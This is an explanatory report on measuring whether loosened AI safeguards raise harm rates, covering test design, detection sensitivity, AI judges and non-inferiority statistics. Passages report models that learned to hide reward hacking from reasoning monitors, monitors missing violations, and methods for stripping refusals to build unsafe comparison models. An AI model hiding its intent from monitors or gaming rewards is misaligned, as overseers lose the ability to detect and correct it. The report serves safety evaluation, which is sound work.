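Replays use a random sample of traffic, while most published safety tests use prompts that developers chose for their difficulty. OpenAI built its main test set for GPT-6 Astra around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that "error rates are not representative of average production traffic". It also ran the tests without the outer safeguards that protect the real product. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), which covers voice models, says that its tests are "not prevalence weighted", meaning that they don't reflect how often each kind of request occurs.

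A deployment's harm rate depends on both the failure rate for each type of request and how common that type is:

harm rate = sum over request types of (share of traffic × failure rate)

If a model fails on 10% of very difficult prompts, and such prompts appear in 1 in 10,000 sessions, they cause only 0.1 harmful sessions per 10,000. Easier requests could cause far more, even with a failure rate of 0.1%, because they are much more common. A test that contains only difficult prompts doesn't measure the harm from easier requests.

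Two sets of difficult prompts can even give opposite results about which model is safer. On the emotional reliance tests in the GPT-Live card, the new voice model's safety score fell from 0.88 to 0.82 on prompts from real users, but rose from 0.72 to 0.91 on prompts that OpenAI generated. The fall was not statistically significant. OpenAI says the two sets cover different risks, and that failures on real prompts can be subtler.

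The way a prompt set is built can also favour one side. If developers collect prompts on which the strict configuration failed, that configuration will look bad on them, and the light one will look better than it is because it will answer some of them harmlessly by luck alone. OpenAI makes a similar point about its jailbreak tests, saying that lower refusal rates for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are "expected" because the prompts were designed to break earlier models.

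Difficult prompts also predicted changes in live traffic poorly. Williams and colleagues examined types of forbidden content whose real rate changed by at least half. OpenAI's difficult prompts predicted the direction of the change correctly in 7 of 13 cases, about as well as chance, while replays did so in 12.

A fixed set of test messages can match live results more closely if it resembles real use. In OpenAI's sycophancy tests on messages resembling ordinary traffic, the score fell 64%, from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. That is close to the drops of 69% and 75% in the live A/B tests.

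### Dilution

Even with perfectly comparable users, a real increase in harm can be hard to detect when all sessions are counted together. Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions at launch, and that in the rest Fable 5 performed effectively the same as Mythos 5. Most sessions therefore provide little evidence about what those safeguards do.

In the comparison of 40 shared harms with 46, suppose the configurations act differently in 10,000 of each group's 200,000 sessions:

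| Sessions | Number per configuration | Harmful: strict | Harmful: light | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configurations act differently | 10,000 | 6 | 12 | 2.0 (0.75 to 5.3) |
| Configurations act alike | 190,000 | 34 | 34 | 1.0 (0.62 to 1.6) |
| All | 200,000 | 40 | 46 | 1.15 (0.75 to 1.8) |

Where the restrictions matter, the light configuration has twice as many harmful sessions. Adding 34 unrelated harmful sessions to each side reduces the ratio to 1.15. In general:

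overall ratio = 1 + affected share of strict harm × (ratio in affected sessions − 1)

Here the affected sessions contain 6 of the 40 strict events, or 15%, so harm in them could more than quadruple before the overall ratio reached 1.5.

The doubling is far from certain, since the interval runs from a 25% decrease to a fivefold increase. The study would need about 125,000 affected sessions under each configuration to have an 80% chance of showing that the ratio in those sessions is below 1.5 when the configurations are equal. Affected sessions make up 5% of traffic, so that requires 2.5 million sessions per configuration. If the developer applied the 1.5 limit to all traffic instead, the study would need 375,000 sessions per configuration, but the light configuration would then pass about half the time even if it doubled harm in the affected sessions.

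Separating out the affected sessions also gives a more precise estimate of the *total* increase. *Zero to Hero* (2021), a paper on online experiments, describes estimating the effect among affected users and multiplying it by the share of users affected. Here, multiplying the increase of 6 per 10,000 affected sessions by the 5% of sessions affected gives the same overall increase as before, 0.3 per 10,000. But the upper bound falls from 1.06 to 0.65 because chance variation in the other sessions no longer counts. The light configuration now passes against a margin of 1.

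If loosening has no effect on the other sessions, as this calculation assumes, the developer can truthfully say that loosening adds fewer than 0.65 harmful sessions per 10,000 overall. The developer should also say that harm may have quadrupled in the sessions where the restrictions apply, because that matters to anyone who plans to use the light configuration mainly for cyber work.

The share of affected sessions also depends on the version of the safeguards and on the users. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says users of the coding tool Claude Code should expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cyber safeguards than with Fable 5. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports Fable 5's pass rates on one test of AI agents as 22.8% on tasks it answered itself, 17.6% on tasks that went to Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall. These figures imply that the safeguards diverted about 15% of the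 tasks, three times the upper limit for ordinary sessions. A 5% figure from June would therefore be wrong for a company of security researchers, and by October it would probably be wrong for anyone.

### Finding the affected sessions fairly

Using refusals to find affected sessions makes the comparison unfair, because the two configurations refuse different kinds of people. Refusals result from the restriction, so selecting on them undoes the random assignment.

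Analysts can instead run the strict configuration's filter on everybody's traffic but let it block requests only in the strict group. An account enters the analysis at the first request that the filter flags, and analysts count all of that account's harmful events from then on. Users in both groups have had the same experience up to that request, so the restriction can't have influenced who is in the analysis. It can influence later flags, because a block changes what the user does next.

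This doesn't work for restrictions that developers have trained into the model, because there is no separate filter to run. Analysts instead have to send each request to both models and see whether the answers differ. *Improving precision of A/B experiments using trigger intensity* (2024) notes that finding every request where they differ takes a lot of resources, and proposes checking a sample. The bias from sampling shrinks in inverse proportion to the sample size.

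Mistakes in choosing affected users are common. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (Chen, Liu and Xu, 2018) reports that about 10% of the LinkedIn experiments that analysed only affected users used to be biased. In one, LinkedIn showed some users a promotion until they had clicked on it or seen it several times, then stopped recording them as part of the experiment. Only the group with the promotion could lose users this way, and it lost the most active ones first. An AI study would have the same bias if the developer suspended accounts after repeated flags and dropped them from the data. The strict group would lose its most persistent attackers and look safer than it was.

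Chen and colleagues recommend checking the number of affected accounts in each group. If the developer assigned equal numbers of accounts to each configuration, these counts should be about equal. Suppose the filter flags 5,000 accounts in the strict group and 5,300 in the light one. A chi-squared test, which measures how far counts are from what chance would produce, gives a p-value of about 0.003. A difference this large would rarely arise by chance, so before comparing harm, the developer should find out what else is affecting which accounts enter the analysis.

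One likely cause is that users knew about the restrictions in advance. People who have read that the light configuration writes exploits may ask for one in their first message, while people on the strict configuration never try. In that case, it is safer to define the affected group by what users did *before* assignment, such as sending a security request in the previous month. This dilutes the effect somewhat by including users whom the restrictions never affect, but the configuration can't have changed who is in the group.

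The affected group also has a different mix of users from the whole population. *Addressing Hidden Imperfections in Online Experimentation* (2022) gives an example with two types of user in a ratio of 1 to 2. The change affects 10% of the first type and 50% of the second, so the ratio among affected users is 1 to 10, and an average over them mostly reflects the second type. Analysts can reweight the results to represent a different mix, such as the customers a developer hopes to attract.

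### Assigned and actual configurations

People in a study don't always use the configuration they are assigned. Some never turn on the looser setting, some get approval for it halfway through, and some lose access after breaking the rules. Analysts can group sessions by the configuration each user was assigned or by the one each session used.

Grouping users by the configuration they actually use brings confounding back. If a developer bans the worst offenders from the light configuration and they continue on the strict one, any harm they cause later counts against the strict configuration, and the light one appears safer with each ban. Grouping users by the configuration they were assigned keeps the original comparison, which is why medical researchers usually prefer it when they test whether a treatment works.

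In a non-inferiority test, however, grouping by assignment can make it too easy to pass. If half of the light group never turn the looser setting on, they behave like the strict group and pull the difference towards zero. Analysts can correct for this by dividing the difference by the gap in actual use:

effect among users who follow their assignment = difference by assignment ÷ (share using light in the light group − share using light in the strict group)

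In one example, the group offered the light configuration had 44 harmful sessions and the strict group had 40. The upper bound on the increase was 0.95 per 10,000, within the margin of 1. If only half of the light group's use was under the light configuration, and none of the strict group's was, the bound doubles to 1.9 and the light configuration fails. This correction assumes that being offered the light configuration has no effect on people who don't use it. Developers should report both bounds, because the first describes the effect of offering access and the second describes the effect of using it.

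Shared accounts also mix the groups. OpenAI forbids approved customers from sharing or selling their access and tells them not to use the same workspace for products that serve outside customers. But some people will break the rules, and a strict-group user who borrows a login from a colleague in the less restricted group has effectively changed groups. Assigning each company as a whole to one group reduces this problem, as does treating all of one verified person's accounts as a single unit.

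Stolen accounts are a more serious issue, because a login that unlocks a less restricted model is worth more to a thief. Anthropic pays contractors to watch black markets for leaked credentials and other threats. If a criminal uses a defender's stolen access to break into a hospital, the attack should count against the light configuration, because it happened partly because that configuration existed and someone could steal access to it. An attack through a stolen strict account should likewise count against the strict configuration. A developer may be tempted to leave out such attacks because the approved user did nothing wrong, but the test would then measure only how vetted users behave and miss harm that comes from giving them access.

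## Are harmful events detected equally well in both?

An attack through a stolen account adds to the measured harm rate only if the developer finds out about it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that this is difficult because each request made with a stolen key looks ordinary on its own. A study can compare only detected harm, so if monitoring works better on one configuration, the two can have the same detected rate but very different true rates.

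### From an event to a count

A harmful session has to get through several steps before it appears in the results, and it can drop out at any of them:

| Step | How a harmful session can drop out |
|---|---|
| The system logs the session | The customer has an agreement under which the developer stores nothing |
| A classifier or a person flags it | The classifier misses it, and no victim complains |
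| A reviewer judges it | The reviewer takes a real attack for an authorised test |
| An analyst records it | The analyst merges it with another report or files it under the wrong configuration |

Losses at each stage of detection multiply. Suppose the system logs 90% of harmful sessions, the monitoring flags 60% of those, reviewers judge 85% of the flagged ones correctly, and analysts record 98% of the confirmed ones. The *detection sensitivity*, the share of true harmful events that are counted, is then 0.90 × 0.60 × 0.85 × 0.98, or about 45%.

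Harmless sessions can also get into the count, for example when a reviewer mistakes a penetration tester's authorised work for a crime. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless sessions that analysts count as harmful. Together, the two errors give:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

### Equal errors

Suppose the true rates are 2 harmful sessions per 10,000 under the strict configuration and 4 under the light one. Under both, the monitoring catches half of the harmful sessions and wrongly adds one harmless session per 10,000. The observed rates per 10,000 are:

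strict: 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2

light: 0.5 × 4 + 1 = 3

The false positives cancel out when analysts subtract one rate from the other, but the missed events don't, so a true increase of 2 looks like an increase of 1. In general:

observed difference = true difference × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Specificity* is the share of harmless sessions that the monitoring does not flag as harmful. Here it is 99.99%, so the observed difference is about half the true difference.

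In a non-inferiority test, this kind of error makes researchers more likely to claim safety. If the margin is 2 per 10,000, the light configuration in this example is just bad enough to be unacceptable, and with perfect detection it would have a 5% chance of passing. With these errors, the chance rises to about 64% with 200,000 sessions per configuration and over 99% with 1,000,000, because a larger sample reduces random error but not the bias from uneven detection.

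False positives distort a ratio limit, but missed events do not if the monitoring misses the same share under both configurations. If it misses half of the harmful sessions under each and adds no false ones, the observed rates are 1 and 2 per 10,000, and the ratio is still 2. The false positives in the example reduce the ratio to 1.5. A ratio limit therefore suits a developer whose reviewers confirm every flagged event but who suspects that the monitoring misses many. At 50% sensitivity, however, the study needs twice as many sessions to detect the same number of events.

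### Unequal errors

Now suppose there are no false positives, but the monitoring catches 80% of harmful sessions under the strict configuration and 40% under the light one. With the same true rates, the results per 10,000 are:

strict: 0.8 × 2 = 1.6

light: 0.4 × 4 = 1.6

The light configuration causes twice as much harm as the strict one, but the study finds no difference. If sensitivity in the light configuration were 30%, its observed rate would be 1.2, and it would look safer than the strict one.

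Unequal detection can also make the light configuration look more harmful than it is. Users of GPT-5.5-Cyber, for example, face what OpenAI calls "stronger verification and account-level controls". Suppose closer monitoring catches 80% of harmful sessions among these vetted users, while only 40% are caught among the public. If the true rate is 2 per 10,000 in both groups, the measured rates would be 1.6 and 0.8. The light configuration would look twice as harmful because the developer monitored it more closely. A developer that noticed this might be tempted to monitor its trusted users less.

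For a ratio, the distortion is easy to calculate when false positives are negligible:

observed ratio = true ratio × (light sensitivity ÷ strict sensitivity)

If detection under the light configuration might be only half as good as under the stricter one, the upper bound on the observed ratio must be below 0.75 to meet a ratio limit of 1.5.

### Errors by AI judges

Chouldechova and colleagues show that an AI judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still give a misleading comparison. In their example, both systems give harmful answers to half of the prompts, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly. On average, it reports a harmful-answer rate of 46% for one system and 60% for the other.

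This happens because the judge's error rates differ between the two systems. The figures imply that it catches 76% of the first system's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, compared with 90% and 30% for the second system. These error rates can even make the safer system look worse. If the second system gave harmful answers to only 40% of prompts, making it the safer one, the judge would report 54%.

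Chouldechova and colleagues cite cases where judges probably made different errors on different models. Two judges often mistook a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, a mistake they rarely made with other models. Another study found that attacks succeeded less often on models that wrote longer answers, but this could be partly because judges make different errors on long texts. AI judges can also favour their own model's writing. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's accuracy separately for each system, which researchers rarely do.

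When Fable 5 is compared with Mythos 5, the judge is scoring two different models in the sessions where Fable falls back to Opus 4.8, and these are the sessions where the restrictions make a difference.

A judge needs a far lower false positive rate on live traffic than in a test with difficult prompts. If it wrongly flags 0.10% of harmless sessions under the strict configuration and 0.11% under the light one, it falsely adds 1 harmful session per 10,000 to the measured difference, as much as the whole margin in many of the earlier examples. Human reviewers therefore need to confirm the flags before anyone counts them, although this can't recover the harmful events that the judge missed.

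How much the judge misses also depends on what it reads. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra looked for violations by GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of them when it had only a log of the agent's actions, and 51% when it also had the agent's full written reasoning. OpenAI's published account doesn't explain why or give the number of logs, so the figures may not be reliable, and in other tests the written reasoning helped monitors. But if a developer gave its monitor only action logs for the strict configuration and added full reasoning for the light one, then at these rates the monitor would catch 81% of violations in the strict configuration and 49% in the light one. The light one would look 40% less harmful even if the two were equally harmful.

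### Data retention

Anthropic set a 30-day storage rule for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 partly to catch misuse that shows up only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also look harmless one request at a time. At launch, the rule applied even to business customers who had *zero data retention*, an arrangement under which the developer checks requests and answers but doesn't store them.

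The rule covered both configurations, which helped make them comparable, but many regulated companies couldn't accept it. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a system that stores the data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero retention. If analysts compared those customers with Mythos users under the 30-day rule, they could see patterns across sessions only in the Mythos group.

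Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* describes the early version that reached customers in November. Customers keep their data for 30 days, and Anthropic runs occasional 15-minute checks for signs of cyberattacks. If a check finds a problem, the customer and Anthropic both get an alert, but Anthropic can't see the data behind it. Anthropic can count the alerts, but it needs the customer's help to find out which ones were harmful events. Customers might differ in how many alerts they investigate, and some might close most of them unread.

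OpenAI still offers zero data retention to eligible API customers. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), its existing safety systems for these customers evaluate each interaction separately, and its staff can't see the content even after a flag. In August the company previewed Private Safety Processing, an automated system that looks for patterns across related interactions and sends OpenAI only a limited signal, such as the type of activity and its severity. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gives an example of such a pattern, in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one.

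OpenAI's trusted access programme for cybersecurity doesn't include zero retention by default, so its users may be easier to monitor than many ordinary business customers. Suppose checks on single interactions catch 50% of harmful sessions and checks across interactions catch 80%. If all of the light configuration's traffic gets the second kind of check, but half of the strict configuration's traffic gets only the first, sensitivity is 80% under the light configuration and 65% under the strict one. With a true rate of 2 harmful sessions per 10,000 in both, the observed rates would be 1.6 and 1.3 per 10,000. Analysts can avoid this problem by comparing only customers with the same retention arrangement, although the result may not apply to other customers.

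### Blocked attempts

A restriction also produces records of blocked attempts, which are easy to mistake for harm. In the earlier count, the strict configuration had 40 cases of misuse or malfunction and the less restricted one had 76, of which 30 involved cyberattack help that the strict configuration would have blocked. If users of the strict configuration made 30 similar attempts and a misuse team logged each block as an incident, the totals would be 70 and 76, and the increase would look like 0.3 per 10,000 instead of 1.8.

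A blocked attempt is useful evidence of what users want to do, but it isn't a harmful event if the definition requires the AI to have helped, so analysts should report blocked attempts separately. They also need to check what happened next, because the less capable model that answers after a block might give harmful help.

Turning off a filter can also hide harmful events. If human reviewers use the filter's flags to choose which sessions to read, they lose those flags when the developer removes the filter from the light configuration. The developer can avoid this by letting the filter run without blocking, as in the analysis of affected sessions.

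### Harm outside the platform

A developer's logs may show that a model wrote a working exploit, but any break-in happens on someone else's network, perhaps months later. The victim may never learn that the attacker used an AI, let alone which access level. Harm is probably harder to detect under the light configuration, because an attacker who gets a complete exploit from one request leaves few traces, while one who is refused may try dozens of phrasings, any of which could trigger a flag.

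Reporting delays can also make the newer configuration look safer. If a developer counts harm in June, complaints about a January session under the strict configuration have had five months to arrive, while complaints about an April session under the light one have had only two. Analysts should follow every session for the same length of time.

One solution is to define a harmful event by what the AI did in the session, such as giving working attack code to someone without authorisation. Analysts can then look for the same evidence under both configurations. However, this measures potentially harmful help rather than damage, and the share of that help that leads to damage may differ between vetted professionals and the public.

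### When the visible signs of misbehaviour disappear

How a developer trains a model can also make monitoring worse. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour such as *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score by taking an unintended shortcut. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google analysed a small training run, not part of any production model, that had put pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning.

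Over the course of training, signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A developer that tracked only the words would have wrongly concluded that the model was behaving much better. In a comparable run without this pressure, the model's talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure caused the model to talk about hacking less.

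A monitor that catches only the hacks a model mentions would have dropped in sensitivity from 88.8% to 63.6%. If the number of hacks rose by 26%, as the signs of hacking did, the monitor would have counted about 10% fewer hacks.

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported that penalising a model's "bad thoughts" doesn't stop most misbehaviour and makes the model hide its intent. Google avoids training directly against its monitors for this reason, according to a passage from its report quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*.

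The same thing could happen in a comparison of access levels. If a developer trains the strict configuration to avoid answers that a classifier flags, and then uses the same classifier to count harm, the strict configuration may look safer than it is. The developer could measure harm better with a classifier it didn't use to train either configuration, together with evidence that doesn't depend on the model's own words, such as the commands an agent ran.

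### Blinded review of random samples

To find out what the monitoring misses, people have to read sessions that it didn't flag. Reviewers should get a random sample of these from both configurations, without knowing which one each session came from. If they know, they may look harder for harm in the configuration they expect to be dangerous. Analysts can remove model names and notices about blocked requests, but this blinding is never perfect, because a refusal or an unusually complete exploit may reveal the configuration.

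A modest sample provides little information about rare harms. If reviewers read 2,000 unflagged sessions and find no harmful events, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 15 missed events per 10,000 sessions, far above the rates in the study. Reducing the bound to 1 per 10,000 takes about 30,000 sessions from each configuration. At three minutes per session, that is about 1,500 hours of review for each.

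Reviewers can find more missed events by concentrating on suspicious sessions. Suppose a second classifier scores the roughly 200,000 unflagged sessions under each configuration, and reviewers read the top 1% and a random sample of 2,000 from the rest. Analysts weight each reviewed session by the number of sessions it represents. Finding 35 missed events in the top 1% under the light configuration and 5 under the strict one would be strong evidence of unequal detection. But finding none in the random sample would still be compatible with almost 300 missed events among the lower-scoring sessions.

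Privacy rules make this kind of review difficult. Under Anthropic's 30-day rule for business customers, staff cannot read stored conversations by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can do so through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag. The company would therefore need permission to review unflagged sessions, and would have to do it quickly because it deletes most of the data after 30 days. Where customers hold the data, their security staff could follow the same written instructions and send back only the counts. The developer would then need to check that different companies' reviewers reach the same verdict on a shared set of examples.

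### Planted events

Developers can measure sensitivity with less work by creating harmful sessions themselves. Testers with ordinary-looking accounts carry out realistic attacks on systems the developer owns, and the people who handle the flags don't know which sessions are tests. Suppose testers plant 200 events under each configuration, and the monitoring catches 160 under the strict one and 80 under the light one. The estimated sensitivities are 80% and 40%, with 95% intervals of about 74% to 86% and 33% to 47%. Analysts must remove the planted events before calculating harm rates.

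Real criminals may hide better than testers do, so planted events probably overestimate the monitoring's sensitivity. Planted events also can't measure how often victims report harm that happens elsewhere. They are more useful for showing that the monitoring treats the two configurations differently, provided testers use the same methods and effort on both.

### Correcting the counts

If analysts know the error rates, they can rearrange the formula to estimate the true rate:

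true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

In the example with sensitivities of 80% and 40%, a study of 200,000 sessions per configuration would find 32 harmful sessions under each. Without correcting for sensitivity, the 90% interval for the increase runs from about −0.7 to 0.7 per 10,000, so the light configuration passes with a margin of 1. With the correction, the estimated increase is 2.0, and the interval runs from 0.6 to 3.4. The corrected study shows that harm went up and can't rule out an increase well above the margin.

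The corrected interval is more than twice as wide as the uncorrected one, and planting more events would barely narrow it. Even if the analysts knew both sensitivities exactly, the interval would run from 0.7 to 3.3. Most of the uncertainty comes from having only 32 detected events under each configuration, and dividing by a low sensitivity magnifies it. Better monitoring or more sessions would help more.

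If analysts can't measure sensitivity well, they can still calculate how unequal detection would have to be to change the verdict. In the earlier study, each configuration had 1,000,000 sessions, with 200 harmful sessions detected under the strict configuration and 230 under the light one. The light configuration passed comfortably with a margin of 1 per 10,000. It would fail if the monitoring caught every harmful session under the strict configuration but less than about 87% of them under the light one. A developer that can't show its detection rates are at least that close doesn't have good evidence that the increase in harm is below the margin.

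## When can a passed test still fail to show comparable safety?

The study with 200 and 230 harmful sessions in 1,000,000 passed comfortably with a margin of 1 per 10,000. Even if the developer fixed this margin in advance, and users and monitoring were alike under both configurations, the result could be misleading. More data of the same kind wouldn't fix most of the possible problems.

### Could the study have found a difference?

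Two drugs can look equally good in a trial because both work or because neither does. Drugs for depression, anxiety and seasonal allergies are known to work, yet they often fail to beat a placebo in well-run trials. A trial comparing a new antidepressant with an old one might therefore find them equivalent even though neither helped the patients in that trial.

ICH E10, an international guideline on choosing control groups that FDA has adopted, uses the term *assay sensitivity* for a study's ability to show a difference when one exists. A trial demonstrates this ability when it finds a difference, but not when it passes a non-inferiority test. The guideline raises the same issue for safety, because when a trial finds that a drug doesn't cause a side effect, readers need to know whether the trial would have detected it.

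Researchers also have less reason to be careful when they hope to find no difference. Sloppy work usually hides differences, which undermines a trial meant to show that a drug works but can help a non-inferiority trial pass. Some errors instead add random noise, which widens the interval and makes passing harder. The causes of hidden differences listed in ICH E10 include patients who don't take the drug or who take something else as well. Similarly, users in an AI test may never turn on the looser setting or may use another company's model.

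The guideline also describes a subtler cause, which is that a doctor who knows every patient in the trial is getting an active drug may tend to read borderline blood pressures as normal. Similarly, reviewers who know that every session came from a model with safeguards may judge borderline sessions in both groups to be harmless. Hiding which configuration produced a session doesn't prevent this.

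### Adding a third arm

Medical researchers address this problem with a trial that has three groups, or *arms*, which receive the new drug, the old drug and a placebo. If the old drug clearly beats the placebo, the trial can detect a drug that works, so comparing the new drug with the old one is informative. For AI, the third arm is a configuration known to be less safe, such as the same model with its safeguards removed.

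Suppose a developer sends 2,000 dangerous requests to all three, with a margin of 2 percentage points, and then repeats the test with a different set of requests:

| Harmful answers out of 2,000 | Strict | Light | Safeguards removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 60 | 66 | 70 |
| Second set | 60 | 66 | 900 |

The light configuration passes on both sets, with an upper bound of about 1.2 points. But on the first set the model without safeguards passes too, with an upper bound of about 1.4. Passing a test that an unprotected model can also pass isn't evidence that the light configuration is safe. On the second set, removing the safeguards adds 42 points, so the light configuration loses at most about 3% of the safeguards' protection.

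The first result could occur because the model doesn't know enough to do harm. For this reason, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that companies should test models both before and after adding safeguards. They compared four models, all now old, on their knowledge of chemistry and their willingness to answer dangerous chemistry requests. Gemini 1.5 Pro and OpenAI's o1 both complied with fewer than 15% of the requests. But Gemini got only 45% of the knowledge questions right, while o1 got 70–75%, so o1's refusals withheld much more knowledge. Loosening Gemini's restrictions might add little harm, but that would be poor evidence about the effect of loosening o1's.

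*A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to build the third arm. One is to retrain the model on harmful requests paired with compliant answers, and 51 examples were enough for Meta's Llama models. The other is to suppress the internal activity associated with refusal. Dombrowski and colleagues multiplied each model's score on hazardous biology questions by its rate of compliance with dangerous requests. The gap in this combined score between the protected and unprotected versions grew with model size, so developers need to rebuild the third arm for each new model.

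For safety, the third arm has to stay in the laboratory or in replays of old requests, so a study of live traffic needs indirect evidence that it could have detected a difference. ICH E10 accepts a record of similar studies that reliably found differences, if the new study was run the same way. AI developers have few such studies. The guideline also suggests checking whether the standard treatment performed as usual. If the strict configuration's harm rate is a fifth of what it was in earlier months, something has probably changed in the users or the monitoring.

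An unprotected model is also an easy test of whether a study can detect harm, because its harmful answers may be blatant. A study that detects a 42-point increase might still miss a 3-point increase from subtle, partial help. Adding a fourth arm with a modest, known weakness would be better. For example, Anthropic could use Fable 5's June classifier with the technique that Amazon's researchers used to get around it.

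### Measuring how well a test discriminates

Kaur gives a formula for how much a clean result is worth. Let q₁ be the probability that a test draws out harm from an unsafe model, and q₀ the probability that it does so from an acceptable one. Each independent run that finds no harm then provides this much evidence of safety, in bits:

|log₂[(1 − q₁) ÷ (1 − q₀)]|

Suppose a team of expert attackers would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. Their failure is then nine times as likely with an acceptable model as with an unsafe one (0.9 ÷ 0.1), which amounts to 3.17 bits of evidence (log₂ 9). Someone who thought the model equally likely to be acceptable or unsafe before the test should now put the odds at 9 to 1 in favour of acceptable.

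If the attackers would also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, their failure provides only 0.58 bits of evidence, and five independent failures provide less than one did before. A high success rate against unsafe models is therefore not enough to make a test informative. To estimate q₁, developers need a model known to be unsafe, which is another use for the third arm. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests succeed against them.

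### Opposite changes in the same average

A study with good assay sensitivity can still pass because a large increase in one kind of harm cancels a decrease in another. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, shows how this can happen. The study tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, on four sets of questions about safety-related behaviour. Each model answered directly and through three kinds of *scaffold*, the software that turns a model into an agent:

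- In the ReAct set-up, the model reasons in steps and can use simple tools.
- In the multi-agent set-up, a second copy of the model criticises the first answer, and the first copy can then revise it.
- In the map-reduce set-up, the model splits the question into parts, answers them separately and combines the results.

Gringras registered a margin of 2 percentage points in either direction before collecting the data, and analysed 60,112 scored answers. The table shows the change in the share of safe answers compared with answering directly. An asterisk marks the results that passed the equivalence test:

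| Questions about | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social bias | −0.2* | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| Common misconceptions | +0.6* | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| Flattering the user's opinions | +0.3* | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| When to refuse | −5.2 | −0.5* | +6.7 |
| All four | −0.8* | −0.8* | −7.3 |

Overall, the multi-agent set-up was equivalent to answering directly, with a 90% interval from −1.4 to −0.3. But it was 7.6 points worse on social bias, and gains on two other sets of questions almost cancelled this out. Only 4 of the 12 comparisons on individual sets passed. (Map-reduce failed on flattery despite a change of only 0.2 points, because its interval extended just past 2.)

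The overall result also depends on how many questions each set contains, and nobody chose those numbers to match what users ask. If half of the questions had been about bias and the rest had been split equally among the other sets, the multi-agent average would have been about −2.8 points, outside the margin.

Averaging across models also hides differences between them. On flattery, map-reduce made Opus 4.6 worse by 16.8 points and Llama 4 better by 18.8. A company that uses only one of these models would learn almost nothing from the average of 0.2.

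The loss on bias came from questions whose answer was in the text, where accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. Accuracy rose from 96.8% to 98.6% when the text didn't contain the answer and the right response was to say so. The loss therefore doesn't mean that the models became more prejudiced. The critic probably made them too reluctant to commit to an answer, since stronger instructions to check for bias had this effect in a related experiment. Whether that is less safe is debatable, but the overall figure of −0.8 doesn't show the change.

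The study detected a 7.3-point drop under map-reduce, which shows that it could detect a difference, so that set-up partly served as a third arm. But when a question was split up, its parts usually lacked the multiple-choice options, and restoring them recovered 40–91% of the loss in four of the five models tested. Some of the drop therefore came from how the test presented its questions, which makes it weaker evidence that the study could detect a real loss of safety.

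Scoring errors can also distort the result. An earlier version of the study identified refusals by searching for keywords, while the current one uses an AI judge. The keyword method would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings. For example, one change in DeepSeek's behaviour was −14.2 points under keyword scoring and +3.6 under the AI judge. In a side experiment, a faulty program read the word "I" at the start of an answer as a choice of option I, which produced most of a 48-point gap between two agent frameworks. Gringras found the error by reading the raw answers, which is an easy check for any study of harm rates.

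The questions measure fairly mild problems rather than help with attacks, so effects on harmful events may differ in size. Opposite effects could still cancel out in any average. As with grave harms, the remedy is to set a separate margin for each category that matters, each model and each major group of users. When there isn't enough data for that, developers can at least publish the interval for each category next to the overall result.

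### Equal counts with a heavier tail

Restrictions may affect the size of harms more than their number. If a filter cuts off exploit attempts partway through, as Fable 5's did in tests, an attacker under the strict configuration might get a half-finished exploit that causes a little damage, while one under the light configuration completes the exploit. In a simple count, each would be one harmful session.

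Suppose both configurations produce 200 harmful sessions, each of which costs its victims at least $1,000. The probability that a loss exceeds x dollars is (1,000 ÷ x)^α, a common model for losses that are occasionally enormous. A smaller α means that extreme losses are more common. With α = 2 for the strict configuration and 1.2 for the light one:

| | Strict | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful sessions | 200 | 200 |
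| Median loss | $1,400 | $1,800 |
| Expected loss per harmful session | $2,000 | $6,000 |
| Chance that a loss exceeds $1 million | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 4,000 |

Typical losses are similar, but the light configuration's expected loss is three times as high, and its losses above $1 million are about 250 times as common. The study would probably not reveal these differences, because there is a 95% chance that none of the light configuration's 200 harmful sessions would cost more than $1 million.

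Reporting serious events separately is more informative than giving a total that includes minor problems. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the company simulated more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, and the new model received about half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. However, every flag above the severity cut-off counts equally, so the few worst actions could have become worse while the number of flags fell.

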